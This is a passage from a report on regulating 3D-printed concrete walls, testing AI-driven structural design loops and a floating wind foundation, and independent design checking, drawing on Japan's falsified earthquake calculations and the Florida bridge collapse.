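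The factors in the draft's formulas changed sharply as evidence came in. For walls that mainly carry weight, the first draft multiplied the calculated strength by 0.65, as for ordinary concrete, and by a further 0.80 because the wall was printed. ICON then reported that additional testing showed the result could be unsafe, and proposed replacing the 0.80 with 0.60. The third draft replaces it with 0.45. Within a year, the strength allowed for such a wall fell from 52% to 29% of the calculated strength.

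ICON raised the problem even though a lower factor makes printed walls less competitive, which is a reason to have manufacturers on the committee. The problem is also a reason for caution about the other factors, because it concerned the simplest thing a wall does, carrying weight, and was raised only after printers had been building walls for years.

### Inspection during printing

On site, a special inspector first checks that the mix, printer model, nozzle opening, reinforcement and bead size match the construction documents and the prequalification results. While the printer is working, the inspector returns at least once a day to measure the beads and the wall and record tears and places where too little material came out. The vertical steel must be inspected before the crew fills the cores around it.

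The daily checks include sampling the fresh material, and the laboratory crushes some of the samples after 7 and 28 days. The average of any three consecutive strength tests must reach the specified strength. Once a week, someone must also saw at least five cubes from the building or a similar mock-up wall.

ICON wanted to drop the weekly sawing, arguing that prequalification and moulded samples already covered strength. The committee kept it but wrote an exemption that officials could grant to houses of up to two storeys within certain size limits. Abdul Peerzada called a provision in this section a loophole, apparently meaning the exemption, and the committee voted seven to five to remove it. The exemption would have covered many of the buildings that companies now print.

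Even with weekly sawing, nobody tests the bond between layers on the actual building. The sawn cubes go into a press that squeezes the layers together, and the draft requires bending and pulling tests only at prequalification. The construction documents must specify a maximum delay between layers, but the delay is not on the inspector's list. An inspector who visits once a day would not see a twenty-minute pause while the crew cleared a blocked hose.

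The printer can record such a pause. The draft requires logs of the mix, the admixture doses, the time of each layer and the weather, which the engineer or the official can ask to see. However, this requirement is in the prequalification rules, and the draft does not clearly extend it to the building. Officials could close the gap with little extra work by requiring the same log for every wall and checking each delay against the longest one the producer tested. Logs of the wall are more useful than logs of the test prints because officials can use them to check whether the machine stayed within the tested conditions.

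Some producers want logs to replace physical checks. Trevor Ragnor asked the committee to accept photographs and digital records instead of sawn sections as proof that neighbouring beads touch. The committee recorded the idea as approved with minor modifications, but the third draft still requires sawing. Keeping that requirement makes sense while the evidence is limited. A log records what the machine measured, so if a sensor is faulty, the machine can act on a wrong reading and the log will show the same wrong reading.

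### Earthquakes and damp

The International Code Council's *ICC 1150-2026 Standard for Automated Construction Technology for 3D Printing Walls* (2026) limits seismic design to Categories A and B. These are the two lowest of the six categories in American codes, which are based on the expected shaking, the soil and the importance of the building. Under the standard's third draft, a builder in a higher category can use printed walls to resist earthquakes only with further testing and analysis that the local authority approves. Alternatively, another part of the building can resist the earthquake forces.

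Ragnor asked the committee to allow Categories C and D where analysis or full-scale tests showed compliance with the general codes, noting that the limit keeps printed walls out of markets such as California, Utah and the Pacific Northwest. The committee took no action because the request fell outside that round of review. One technical argument for the limit is that the draft's test pushes a wall sideways slowly until it fails, while an earthquake shakes it back and forth many times. A joint that survives one push may open further with each reversal.

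Larry Stevig, another commenter, raised the problem of damp. Builders commonly leave printed walls without cladding or a barrier against rain and air, and may coat them with paint that traps moisture. Stevig proposed that the material should let a wall dry out, but could not name a standard for testing this. The committee approved the comment with modifications, but the third draft contains no such test and leaves the wall's outer envelope to the general building code. New Zealand's leaky homes were approved under rules with the same gap. Printed walls have no timber frame to rot, but water can still corrode thin steel near the surface.

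### When the machine changes

The third draft requires the producer to repeat field prequalification "yearly or whenever a substantive change is made" to the material, the mix or the printing system, whichever comes first. This is a useful model for any machine whose behaviour can change after approval. The yearly test catches changes that nobody reports, such as pump wear, while the other trigger covers changes the producer makes on purpose.

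At ICON's suggestion, the committee defined the printing system to include the software that controls the flow of material and the nozzle's speed and position, so a software update could require new tests. The initial inspection list covers the printer model, the mixing and delivery equipment and the nozzle, but not the software version. The draft also leaves "substantive change" undefined, so the term has its ordinary meaning. It does not require the producer to tell anyone about an update, whereas the holder of a German general approval must report any change to the information on which the approval is based.

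A second sentence in the same clause weakens the rule by letting the building official accept a prequalified system without more testing if the producer has used it "without substantive modification". That sentence was not in the first draft. It came from a proposal by Ragnor, who wanted to spare companies repeated tests when they print many similar houses. An official could read it as removing the yearly test, so that only changes the producer itself considers substantive would require a new one. The International Code Council's *ICC 1150 Permissive to mandatory verbiage revisions* (2025) lists wording revisions for the final draft, and none of them change this clause.

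A workable definition would start from what prequalification measures and call a change substantive if it could alter the bond, the contact width or the strength of the material. A new screen layout for the operator could not affect these, but a faster route around corners could, because it changes the delay between layers and how much neighbouring beads overlap. A fix that makes the pump restart more smoothly could also affect them, even though the company would regard it as an improvement and might see no reason to test it.

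When it is unclear whether a software change requires new tests, an engineer can often find out without printing anything. The engineer runs the old and new versions on the same stored wall design and compares the commands each sends to the nozzle and pump. If the commands are identical, the old tests still apply. This works less well when the program reacts to sensors, because a different command changes the next reading, so recorded readings cannot show what the new version would have done.

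The rule is harder to apply to software that learns. If a printer adjusts its water dose, speed and nozzle height by learning from each wall it prints, the rule could require new test prints after every job, but a looser reading could let a year of small adjustments accumulate between tests because none seemed substantive at the time.

The producer could freeze the program after prequalification and let it learn only between approved versions. Each new version would then count as one change, with its own tests. This would be simple to enforce, since an inspector would only have to compare version numbers, but the producer would lose some of the benefit of learning.

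Alternatively, the producer could qualify a range for each setting the learning program may adjust. The draft already does this for weather and for delays, where the test prints use the longest pause the crew will allow. Testing four settings at their lowest and highest values gives 16 combinations. At two prints and 60 sawn or drilled specimens per combination, that comes to 32 prints and 960 specimens. Engineers could test only the combinations they expect to be worst, but they would then depend on that judgment being right. A separate, fixed program would stop the printer whenever the learning program tried to leave the tested range. The official would have to examine this simple program closely, but could spend less time on how the other one had learned.

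Approval by model also becomes less reliable once each printer learns from its own jobs. The draft requires tests for each combination of mix and "printing system model", on the reasonable assumption that two printers of the same model behave alike. But a printer that has spent a year working in Arizona may handle the same mix differently from one that has worked in Maine. The official would then need test results for the particular machine on site, in its current state, even if another printer of the same model had just passed.

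## What experiments show about structures designed by AI

A concrete printer can make test walls before it builds a real one, but a program that designs a different structure each time has no standard product to test, so researchers have tested the programs themselves. In several 2026 studies, they had AI systems design structures and counted how many designs met the rules. One design also went to an outside body for approval.

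### How a design loop works

A language model can turn a written request into a list of dimensions and materials, but it is poor at working out how strong the result will be. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Concrete Barrier Design*, asked three language models to design 60 concrete highway barriers whose strength fell within a set range. Working alone, the models succeeded in 7–12% of cases. When the researchers connected the smallest model to a strength calculation and let it revise its designs, it succeeded in 98%.

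In this design loop, the language model proposes a design, physics software calculates its stresses and movements, and fixed rules compare the results with the limits. Any failures go back to the language model, which changes the design, and the cycle repeats until everything passes or the program reaches its maximum number of attempts.

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes beams, trusses and small frames, software checks them against Chinese codes, and the model revises the designs that fail. The software uses finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how each one stretches and bends. For example, the language model might propose a rectangular beam with a span of 12 metres. The rules allow it to sag by 1/250 of its span,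 or 48 mm, but the software predicts 58 mm. The language model then receives a message that the sag is 21% over the limit, with an instruction to deepen the beam or use a better material. A beam 10% deeper is about a third stiffer, so it sags by about 44 mm and passes.

Luo and colleagues ran 44 such tasks ten times each. The loop raised the share of designs that complied with the code checks from 57% to 99%. The remaining failures were all frames with poor layouts, which the loop could not repair because it changed only sizes. The program reported these designs as failures and listed the rules they broke, so an engineer could take over.

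Replacing the language model with one from another company made no detectable difference in a trial of only five tasks. If that result holds more widely, an official would gain more from examining the physics software and the rules than from examining the language model, which its maker may replace within months.

### Passing checks that the program never saw

A high pass rate shows that the loop can satisfy the checks inside it. A held-out check, a test or analysis that the designer could not optimise against, gives some idea of whether the design is also sound in other respects. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) added such checks to a benchmark of 3,577 buildings, each with a shape, a site and the limits that apply there under Chinese, European, American, Japanese, Indian or New Zealand codes.

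The program PE-Loop first looks for the narrowest columns that satisfy the checks, choosing among 45 widths from 0.30 to 2.50 metres. If even the widest columns fail, a language model picks one larger change, such as adding a wall or a core, the stiff shaft that usually surrounds stairs and lifts. The program can run up to 15 simulations per building. If it finds no design that passes, it reports that it could not solve the problem.

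Jiang and colleagues scored the program on 130 buildings that needed a change of layout. They left out easier buildings because every system solved nearly all of them, and the hardest because no system solved any of them. The program attempted each of the 130 buildings three times with each of four language models. The ranges below cover the four models, and percentages are shares of all attempts.

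| Check | Part of the loop? | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Code limits on sway, twisting and stiffness | Yes | 77–91% |
| Simulation of a recorded earthquake | No | 58–62% |
| Simulation of recorded or synthetic wind | No | 67–71% |
| Code rule on beam proportions | No | 35–46% |
| All of these together | | 24–36% |

For the earthquake check, the software chose one of 44 recordings of real ground motion and scaled it to the shaking expected at the site. It then compared the building's largest sway with the same limit used in the loop, which had worked with a simplified set of earthquake forces. The language model that did best on the code limits met them in 91% of attempts. About a third of those designs failed the earthquake simulation, and about a quarter failed the wind simulation.

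Some of these failures may not be design faults. A single scaled recording can load a particular building more heavily than the code's smoothed forces do, so a different recording might have produced a different result. The study also did not include human designers, so it cannot show whether engineers who met the same code limits would have done better.

The beam rule gives clearer evidence, because breaking it does not depend on the choice of recording. The Chinese code requires the clear length of a beam between columns to be at least four times its depth. Short, deep beams tend to fail suddenly in earthquakes. PE-Loop did not check this rule. It usually corrected excessive sway by thickening the columns, and its template made beams deeper as columns grew wider. With columns 6 metres apart and 1.2 metres wide, a beam is 4.8 metres long and 0.96 metres deep, a ratio of 5. With columns 1.5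 metres wide, the beam is 4.5 metres long and 1.2 metres deep, and the ratio drops to 3.75, which breaks the rule.

When Jiang and colleagues built the beam rule into the loop, no accepted design broke it. The share of attempts that met the code limits fell from 91% to 62%, because many earlier attempts had met them only by breaking the rule. But the share that passed everything rose from 36% to 45%. Even then, about a quarter of the designs that met every requirement in the loop failed a held-out simulation.

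A further comparison used 59 buildings that a plain search could solve without a language model. The search and PE-Loop met the code limits equally often, on 98% of the buildings. In the held-out wind simulation, PE-Loop's designs passed 72% of the time and the search's designs 19–31%. PE-Loop used 6% more concrete, which seems too little to explain the whole gap, so where each program put the concrete probably mattered too. For an official, this means that two programs with the same record on the written checks can produce designs that behave very differently under a load not used in the design process.

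### When a language model is the judge

In PE-Loop, only the physics software can accept a design. Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving that decision to a language model and changing nothing else. The model received the building's description, the code limits and the proposed dimensions, but no calculated stresses or movements.

In 180 attempts, the language model accepted 89 designs, but the physics software found that 52 of them (58%) broke at least one limit. A stronger language model accepted fewer designs, but 57% of its acceptances were also wrong. When the physics software did the checking instead, the program passed 78% of the attempts. None of these could be false acceptances, because the same software gave the final verdict.

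An engineer who saw only a list of dimensions, as the judge did, would also have to guess how far a tower would sway. The experiment is therefore evidence against approving a structure from its description, but it doesn't show that language models are bad judges when they can run calculations. Other systems in the study could call the physics software and decide when a design was ready. Their results depended heavily on the language model. One of them, Codex, met the code limits in 83% of attempts with one model and 14% with another.

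Physics software can also miss errors because it analyses only a model of the building. Jiang and colleagues illustrate their method with a model of a town hall that their program had split into four unconnected pieces, and the software calculated how each piece moved on its own. That model was not among the scored designs, but it shows that a correct calculation can rest on a wrong model. The held-out simulations use the same type of model as the loop, so they would not reveal an error in the model.

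The code limits in the benchmark mostly apply to the building as a whole. Jiang and colleagues left out the limit on how heavily a column may be compressed because their software does not report the forces in individual members. A design that passes everything in the table could therefore still have an overloaded column. They describe the designs as schematic and warn that the results do not replace review by a licensed engineer.

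### A floating foundation wins approval in principle

One AI-designed structure has gone through outside review. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe a moored steel hull that would float in deep water and carry a 20-megawatt (MW) wind turbine. Their system, The AI Engineer, uses a language model to read the requirements, run engineering programs in the right order and respond when one fails. Older optimisation methods set the hull's shape and dimensions.

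The system begins with a reference foundation for a smaller turbine. It fills the permitted space with small blocks of material and calculates how load flows through them. It then removes blocks that carry little load and adds material where the load is high, until the target weight remains. It widens the hull to suit the larger turbine, in proportion to the square root of the turbine's power, and keeps the hull's height the same. Going from 5 to 20 MW, for example, doubles the width.

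A sizing program then adjusts the diameter and thickness of the steel tubes over 100 rounds to find the lightest version that stays within several limits:

- The platform may tilt by at most 5° on average and 10° at any moment during operation.
- The stress in the steel may not exceed the allowed strength.
- The structure may not vibrate naturally at the rhythm of the turning blades.
- Repeated loading over 25 years may not use up the allowed fatigue life of the welds.

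Another program simulates the turbine, hull and moorings in wind and waves. If a calculation fails or a design exceeds a limit, the system chooses from a prepared list of corrections and tries again.

The AI design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, or about 5,110 tonnes in all. The human baseline, a demonstration foundation called TuQiang, needs 278 tonnes per megawatt, so the AI design uses 8.1% less. More than 200 researchers and engineers worked on TuQiang over two years. The AI design's estimated cost per kilowatt is also exactly 8.1% lower, which suggests that the cost estimate largely follows the weight and adds little separate evidence.

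The AI design is a concept, at an earlier stage than the baseline, and concepts usually gain weight as engineers add stiffeners, access openings and weld details. The co-authors include senior members of the TuQiang project, among them its chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation. They knew the baseline well enough to describe it accurately, but they have an interest in both of the designs being compared.

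Yu and colleagues submitted the best design to the China Classification Society, which writes technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks designs against them. The submission contained drawings and calculations for stability, strength, motion and moorings. The society's experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the overall rationale and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and the structure's behaviour in extreme conditions. The team answered with further analyses and changes to the design, and the society then granted approval in principle.

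An approval in principle confirms that a concept is feasible and complies with the relevant rules at that stage. It does not cover detailed design, fabrication, installation or final type approval. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet produce weld maps, inspection schedules or plans for lifting the hull in the shipyard. The system also cannot fully resolve the impact of breaking waves, which would need wave basin tests or simulations that take a great deal of computing. Nobody has built the foundation, so the approval provides little evidence about the joints and welds where a steel structure in the sea is likely to crack.

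The system saved a complete record of the design process, including its logs and the input files for every calculation, so the team could trace each question in the review to the step that had produced the disputed figure. *StructureClaw* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of record, and it tests whether the files that a structural engineering program produces are consistent and can be run again. Yu and colleagues planned to withdraw the application if the certificate would have hidden the AI's role.

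### What one approval can prove

The AI Engineer uses an automatic reviewer to score each design out of 100, because sending every candidate to a classification society would cost too much. Steel use counts for 30% of the score, cost for 25%, and turbine capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life for 15% each. The search stops when a design scores at least 85 overall and at least 60 on every criterion. Yu and colleagues set the scale with data from 11 real floating wind projects, including TuQiang. The submitted design scored 91, and they treat its approval as proof that the reviewer predicts professional regulators' decisions.

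One approval cannot support that claim. A single pass shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 95% of such designs would be refused, by the earlier formula for tests without a failure. The design was also the highest-scoring candidate, not a random one. The team revised it during the review, so the approved version differed slightly from the one that scored 91.

A different problem is that the threshold does not separate acceptable designs from unacceptable ones. Yu and colleagues chose 85 because it was the 90th percentile among reference projects that had passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten of those approved projects scored below it. A high score mainly identifies designs that are light and cheap for their size. That is a reasonable way to choose among safe designs, but the physics checks earlier in the process have to determine which designs are safe.

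As further support, Yu and colleagues scored the same projects against classification rules and found a rank correlation of 0.72 with the automatic reviewer, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But they did this scoring themselves, so the figure measures agreement between two of their own methods. All the reference projects were also real ones that someone had judged worth pursuing, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reviewer would recognise a design that had been rejected.

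A better trial would have outside reviewers judge a random selection of the system's archived candidates, including low-scoring ones, without knowing the automatic reviewer's scores. If the automatic reviewer gave high scores to designs that the outside reviewers rejected, the developers would learn which faults it overlooks. Until then, the approval is good evidence that an AI system can produce one concept that survives expert questioning, which is still a notable result.

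### Reserves that nobody wrote down

Optimisation removes the reserve strength that an ordinary structure gets from repeated beam sizes and rounding up. Suppose a floor has ten beams. The most heavily loaded is the living-room beam from the earlier reliability example, with a β of 3.8, and the other nine each carry 80% of its load. If a builder uses the same size throughout, those nine have a β of about 5.3 and a negligible chance of failure, so the floor's risk comes almost entirely from the first beam, at one in 14,000 over fifty years. If a program instead trims the nine until each has a β of 3.8, all ten beams are equally likely to fail. Each beam still meets the same target, but if the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is ten times higher, at about one in 1,400.

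The 2026 experiments show this kind of trimming. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the loop brought nearly all designs into compliance while using 5.8% less material. The average of each design's lowest safety factor fell from 10.4 to 6.7, which is still very high, so the trimmed designs were not unsafe by this measure. But the loop could not distinguish pointless excess from reserve that might be useful under a load nobody had considered.

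Wang and colleagues set out to remove excess strength from their barriers. Nine real railing designs had strengths between 1.07 and 2.45 times the design force. The researchers give the average as 1.49, but that figure matches only the eight weaker designs, and the average of all nine is about 1.60. They used the lower figure to set a target range of 1.4 to 1.6, and the program labelled anything above 1.6 "wasteful". When it designed the same barrier 50 times, 49 results fell within the range, compared with only four of the nine real designs. Meeting the target depended on a single strength formula, so a barrier within the range could still break other rules.

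Trimming unneeded concrete and steel saves money and reduces emissions, and some of the extra strength in older buildings is waste. The barriers still had at least 1.4 times the required strength, because the researchers had written that minimum into the rules. An official who wants a program's designs to keep some reserve can also write it into the rules, for example by limiting how close each member may come to its allowed stress or by requiring members to come in a few standard sizes. The program will keep very little strength beyond that reserve, so somebody has to decide how much is enough.

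### Small flaws and sudden buckling

Slender structures can buckle, which ordinary stress checks miss. An upright ruler pressed down from the top stays nearly straight until the load reaches a certain level, then bows out sideways. Engineers can calculate the load at which a perfectly straight member buckles, but real members are slightly bent and real loads are slightly off-centre.

Some structures become weaker as soon as they start to buckle, and for these a small flaw can matter a great deal. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, use a formula that describes the load a structure carries as it moves sideways. In a simplified form for structures that weaken, it is:

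load ÷ ideal buckling load = 1 − Δ/ξ − aξ

Here ξ is how far the structure has moved in its buckling shape, Δ is the size of the flaw and a is how quickly the structure weakens. All three are on the formula's own scale, without units. As ξ grows, the load rises to a peak and then falls. Solving for the peak gives:

highest load ÷ ideal buckling load = 1 − 2√(aΔ)

One of the test structures is a simple frame of two bars that meet at a corner, for which *a* is about 0.38. A flaw of 0.001 reduces the highest load the frame can carry by about 4%, and a flaw of 0.01 reduces it by 12%. Even a very small flaw has a noticeable effect because the reduction grows with the square root of the flaw's size. If *a* were four times as large, the flaw of 0.01 would reduce the highest load by 25%, enough to cut a safety factor of 1.4 to 1.05.

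Optimisation tends to make this worse. Ferrari and Sigmund explain that a search for the stiffest or least stressed structure often produces slender members that carry load mainly along their length, and many of them reach their buckling loads at about the same time. When one bar in an optimised truss is close to buckling, its neighbours are too, whereas in an ordinary truss they may have strength to spare. The different ways of buckling can then combine, which makes the structure more sensitive to flaws, and it fails at a lower load than calculated for a perfect structure. The problem is much older than language models, and Thompson and Hunt developed a general theory of it in *A bifurcation theory for the instabilities of optimization and design*.

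Requiring a minimum buckling load in the design program does not fully solve the problem, because that load is calculated for a structure without flaws. Ferrari and Sigmund instead limited how the structure could behave just after it started to buckle, which made their optimised designs less sensitive to flaws. Their examples were computer models of flat trusses and frames, and the calculation is hard to get right. With a common but unsuitable way of measuring strain, the software gave the wrong answer even for a single straight column, and a finer model would not have corrected it.

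The design loops in the 2026 benchmarks would mostly miss this danger. Luo and colleagues used linear analysis, as did the held-out simulations in *Vibe Building*. Linear analysis assumes that movement grows in proportion to load, which is not true when a structure suddenly gives way. Luo and colleagues did limit the slenderness of compressed bars in trusses, which guards against one bar buckling on its own but not against several buckling together.

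Dents in thin-walled cylinders, such as the columns of many floating foundations, are also hard for inspectors to judge. *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* (2026) reports that small local differences in a dent's shape can cause large differences in buckling strength, and that deeper or larger dents are not necessarily worse. A rule that limits only dent depth could therefore reject a harmless dent and accept a dangerous one.

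An official who receives an optimised slender design could ask the responsible engineer to repeat the buckling analysis with many different flaws, each within the builder's tolerances, using software that allows for large movements. The engineer would then compare the lowest strength found with the loads. If a modest flaw removes much of the strength, the designer can add material where it reduces that sensitivity, or the builder can work to tighter tolerances. For a thin shell, the engineer could also scan the finished surface and calculate the strength of the shape as built.

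## Independent checking of designs

An independent check is a review by someone who had no part in making the design and has no stake in its approval. An engineer who repeats a buckling analysis with many different assumed flaws in the structure is still judging their own design. An independent checker can read the designer's calculations and look for mistakes, or build a separate model from the drawings, recalculate the forces and compare the results. Reading takes less work, but the checker can miss a wrong assumption if the designer has applied it consistently.

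Authorities arrange these checks differently. Florida requires the designer of an unusual bridge to hire an outside firm, which recalculates it with different software. Japan sends the calculations for many larger buildings to specialists at bodies that the prefectural governor appoints, and its national government approves structural software in advance. Checking has failed seriously in both places. In Japan, before the specialist check existed, reviewers accepted falsified software output. In Florida, the reviewer did no calculations for the part of the bridge that broke.

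### How much risk a check removes

Suppose designers make a serious error in a fraction e of designs, and the checker misses a fraction m of those errors. The risk that remains is:

remaining risk = e × m

If 20 designs in 1,000 contain a serious error and the checker misses a quarter of those 20, 5 faulty designs get through. Checking therefore reduces the risk that a design has a serious error from 2% to 0.5%.

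Multiplying is correct only if the checker is no likelier to miss this designer's errors than errors in general. A common-cause error is a mistake that designer and checker share, so the check does not catch it. A mistake in the load assumptions that the Swiss reviewers of Brock Commons took from the project's engineer would have been one. If a fraction c of the designer's errors are of this kind, the formula becomes:

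remaining risk = e × (c + (1 − c) × m)

If a checker misses a quarter of 20 faulty designs, 5 remain. If the checker shares the designer's error in half of the 20, it misses all 10 of those and a quarter of the other 10, leaving 12.5 on average. Adding more checkers barely helps if they all miss the same errors.

| Number of checkers | Faulty designs left per 1,000, no shared errors | Faulty designs left per 1,000, half of errors shared |
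|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 10.2 |

An authority can estimate m by planting known errors in designs and counting how many the checker finds. If a checker finds all of 59 planted errors, the formula for tests without a failure gives 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than 5% of such errors. The estimate is weak evidence of how well the checker finds an AI system's mistakes if engineers base the planted errors on human mistakes they have seen.

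### Falsified earthquake calculations in Japan

In November 2005 the Japanese public learned that Hidetsugu Aneha, a licensed architect who did structural calculations for other firms, had altered or invented earthquake calculations for blocks of flats and hotels. Some of the buildings had far too little reinforcing steel. *構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会 報告書* (2006), the report of an inquiry committee set up by Japan's land ministry (MLIT), lists 98 buildings falsified by Aneha and 8 by others up to 31 March 2006. The 29 public authorities and 6 private inspection bodies that approved them had missed the falsifications. By then officials had recalculated 88 buildings, including a few with honest mistakes, and 75 of them fell short of the legal minimum.

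A later ministry count, MLIT's *姉歯元建築士及び姉歯物件に関係していた業者の関与した物件の建築確認日（当初）について*, links Aneha to 205 buildings. It lists 99 as falsified, one as containing an error and 90 as clean, while the other 15 were cancelled or untraceable. Each permit issued for a falsified design gave him evidence that reviewers would not notice, and the share he falsified rose from 1 of 11 buildings with permits from 1997 to 23 of 31 from 2003 and 11 of 12 from 2005.

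A court sentenced Aneha to five years in prison and fined him 1.8 million yen (牧野, 2010, *耐震偽装と建築士法等の改正*). Investigators concluded that he had acted alone. Developers kept coming back to him because his flats were cheap, had wide openings and few awkward columns or walls, and therefore sold well.

The inquiry committee traced the reviewers' failure to changes over several decades. When the system began in 1950, officials had often designed public buildings themselves and knew at least as much as the architects they reviewed. By 2005 they had lost that experience, structural engineering had become a specialized field, and the number of homes built each year had grown from about 270,000 to 1.23 million. Private inspection bodies, which Japan had allowed since 1999, tended to compete on low fees and speed.

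Software made the problem worse. Reviewers came to treat a printout from a ministry-approved structural program as proof that the building complied, and they rarely examined the model behind it. The same programs let people with little understanding of structures produce calculation reports that looked complete, and the architects who hired them could not spot the defects. Some builders had doubts about the drawings but did not raise them.

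The government then had experts recalculate designs by other engineers. They examined 103 buildings approved by private bodies and 389 blocks of flats and other buildings from across the country. According to *建築基準の遵守（不適正事案対応への技術支援）*, a history by NILIM, the national research institute that helped with the work, about 1% of each group were too weak against earthquakes. This is a rare direct estimate of how often designs that are too weak pass review. The rate for buildings in general is probably somewhat lower, because the experts chose designs with relatively demanding conditions.

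Another 24% of the first group and 13% of the second were strong enough but contained errors in the calculations. Most of these errors came from unrealistic models, where the rules left the modelling to the designer's judgment. The software had analysed these models correctly, so stricter approval of software would have caught few of the errors.

### A stricter law and a shortage of checkers

Japan's revised building law took effect on 20 June 2007. *Revised Building Standard Law and the Present Conditions of the Correspondence* (Sumi, 2007) describes the law's four parts as more detailed technical rules, a second check of structural calculations, fresh ministerial approval of calculation programs, and stricter examination and inspection. The second check applies to buildings designed with the more advanced calculation methods. Expert structural engineers carry it out, usually at a designated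 body.

The new checkers were not ready. MLIT's *確認件数（計画変更を除く）の推移* records that permits in July 2007 fell 39.4% from a year earlier, and that permits for larger and special buildings fell 49.6%. One design nationwide passed the second check that month, and 52 passed in August. Housing starts were down 44% in September, according to The Financial Express' *Japan's housing starts down for fifth month* (2007). In November, construction starts on blocks of flats were still 63.9% lower than a year earlier. The Japan Times' *Slowdown in housing starts* (2008) reports that many construction firms went bankrupt.

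In the year to March 2008, housing starts fell 19.4% to about 1.04 million. Aichi Prefecture's *５年ぶりに減少した住宅建設* attributes this mainly to the longer examinations and little to weaker demand. In October 2007, the national federation of architects' offices (日本建築士事務所協会連合会) objected in a letter to the minister, *改正建築基準法施行の円滑な運用等に関する要望*, that applicants could correct only trivial inconsistencies after submission, that the official handbooks came out late, and that neither designers nor examiners had enough time to learn the rules. In December the ministry set up support centres and cut the number of examiners for simple designs from two to one.

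Permits recovered within about a year. MLIT's *建築確認（交付件数）の推移* shows 56,668 permits in July 2008, 55% more than in July 2007 but still about 6% below July 2006. By then more than 2,000 designs a month were passing the second check.

The check still finds problems after 15 years. *構造計算適合性判定における指摘事項の事例等について*, a guide from the association of Japanese building officials (日本建築行政会議), reports that checkers ask for more explanation or analysis in many applications. Designers could avoid most of these requests by reviewing their own assumptions first, or by explaining the parts of a structure that a standard program cannot represent. The guide does not count the dangerous designs the check has stopped, so the check's benefit is harder to measure than its cost in 2007.

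### What approving software can achieve

Approving a program in advance saves each reviewer from testing it. However, the approval covers the version the ministry examined, and Japanese software companies went on fixing bugs and adding new rules afterwards. The inquiry committee found that designers were therefore using versions that differed from the approved ones. The duty to seek fresh approval under the 2007 law was meant to deal with this. The 3D-printing standard faces the same problem when a company updates the software that controls its printer.

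After the scandal, some Japanese authorities refused any calculation that did not come from an approved program. The committee objected that approval does not guarantee a correct calculation and that the refusal would discourage inventive engineering. It also noted that some buildings that failed under one legal calculation method passed under another, or under the same method with a different model. An independent recalculation will therefore sometimes disagree with the original even though neither contains a mistake. The designer and checker should agree beforehand how large a difference requires an explanation, and which result governs if they cannot explain it. Otherwise the designer can pick the more favourable result.

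To guard against falsified printouts, Uematsu, Ashino and colleagues (2008), in *A Proposal of Detection System against Illegal Structural Design*, suggested that the calculation program sign its own output with a key stored on a secure card. The designer normally signs the calculation, but in this case the designer was the person cheating. An official could use the program's signature to tell whether anyone had altered the file. The signature would prove which program had run and what it had calculated, but not that the model matched the building or that the engineer had entered the correct earthquake load.

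A signed log of every simulation an AI design system runs would stop a developer from deleting the failures before submitting a design. An official would still need someone to compare the simulated model with the drawings.

### A collapsed bridge in Florida

On 15 March 2018 the 53-metre main span of an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing six people and injuring ten. The bridge was a concrete truss, a frame of straight members, with a single row of diagonals between the walkway and the canopy. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, traces the collapse to one node, the joint where the last diagonal and an upright met the walkway at the northern end.

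The diagonal pushed down on the joint and also pushed it outwards, towards the end of the bridge. Steel bars crossing the joint and friction between the concrete surfaces had to stop it from sliding. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, used a formula that, with its chosen values and before a 10% reduction for safety, came to:

sliding resistance = area of steel × stress at which the steel starts to stretch permanently + clamping force

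The clamping force came largely from the bridge's own weight. FIGG multiplied that weight by 1.25, a normal precaution when a structure has to carry the weight. Here the weight helped hold the joint together, so the multiplier made the joint look stronger than it was. Federal bridge engineers strongly recommend a multiplier of 0.90 in this situation, and FIGG's figure for the clamping force was 39% higher than the recommended multiplier would have given.

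FIGG also underestimated the outward push. It had built four computer models of the bridge with two programs, and the models gave very different forces at the nodes. A model of the finished bridge gave the largest forces at both ends, but FIGG designed every node from two of the other models.

The joint cracked as soon as workers removed the temporary supports, and the cracks grew after they moved the span into place and released the steel rods inside the diagonal. FIGG decided to tighten the rods again. Because the diagonal lay at a shallow angle, the rods' outward push was 1.6 times their clamping force. The span fell just after the crew finished tightening them.

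FIGG disputes the finding. Construction Dive reports that consultants hired by the company blamed the contractor for not building the joint to the state's standard specification. Federal investigators agreed that nobody had deliberately roughened the concrete surface at the joint, but the NTSB still named FIGG's errors in calculating load and strength as the probable cause and the inadequate peer review as a contributing cause.

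### What the Florida reviewer left out

State rules required independent peer review of the bridge, partly because it used details and methods that had been in use in Florida for less than five years. The state's manual calls for "an independent verification of the design using different programs and independent processes". FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review, but in June 2016 the state insisted on a separate company, and FIGG asked for bids.

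Louis Berger bid $110,000 to check the bridge design, and two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000. Within a day of FIGG listing the three bids, Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000, and its time was cut from ten weeks to seven. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the nodes, but that the budget and time did not allow it. He modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and calculated the forces in the members. He did not check the nodes or the construction stage when the main span stood alone, which is when it fell.

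Nobody revised the contract to reflect the smaller job. Louis Berger nevertheless signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans complied with state and federal requirements. The firm was not qualified for such reviews, since the state had turned down its application in 2013, but the state's website mistakenly listed it as qualified. Neither FIGG nor the state asked for the letter that would have shown that the firm was not qualified.

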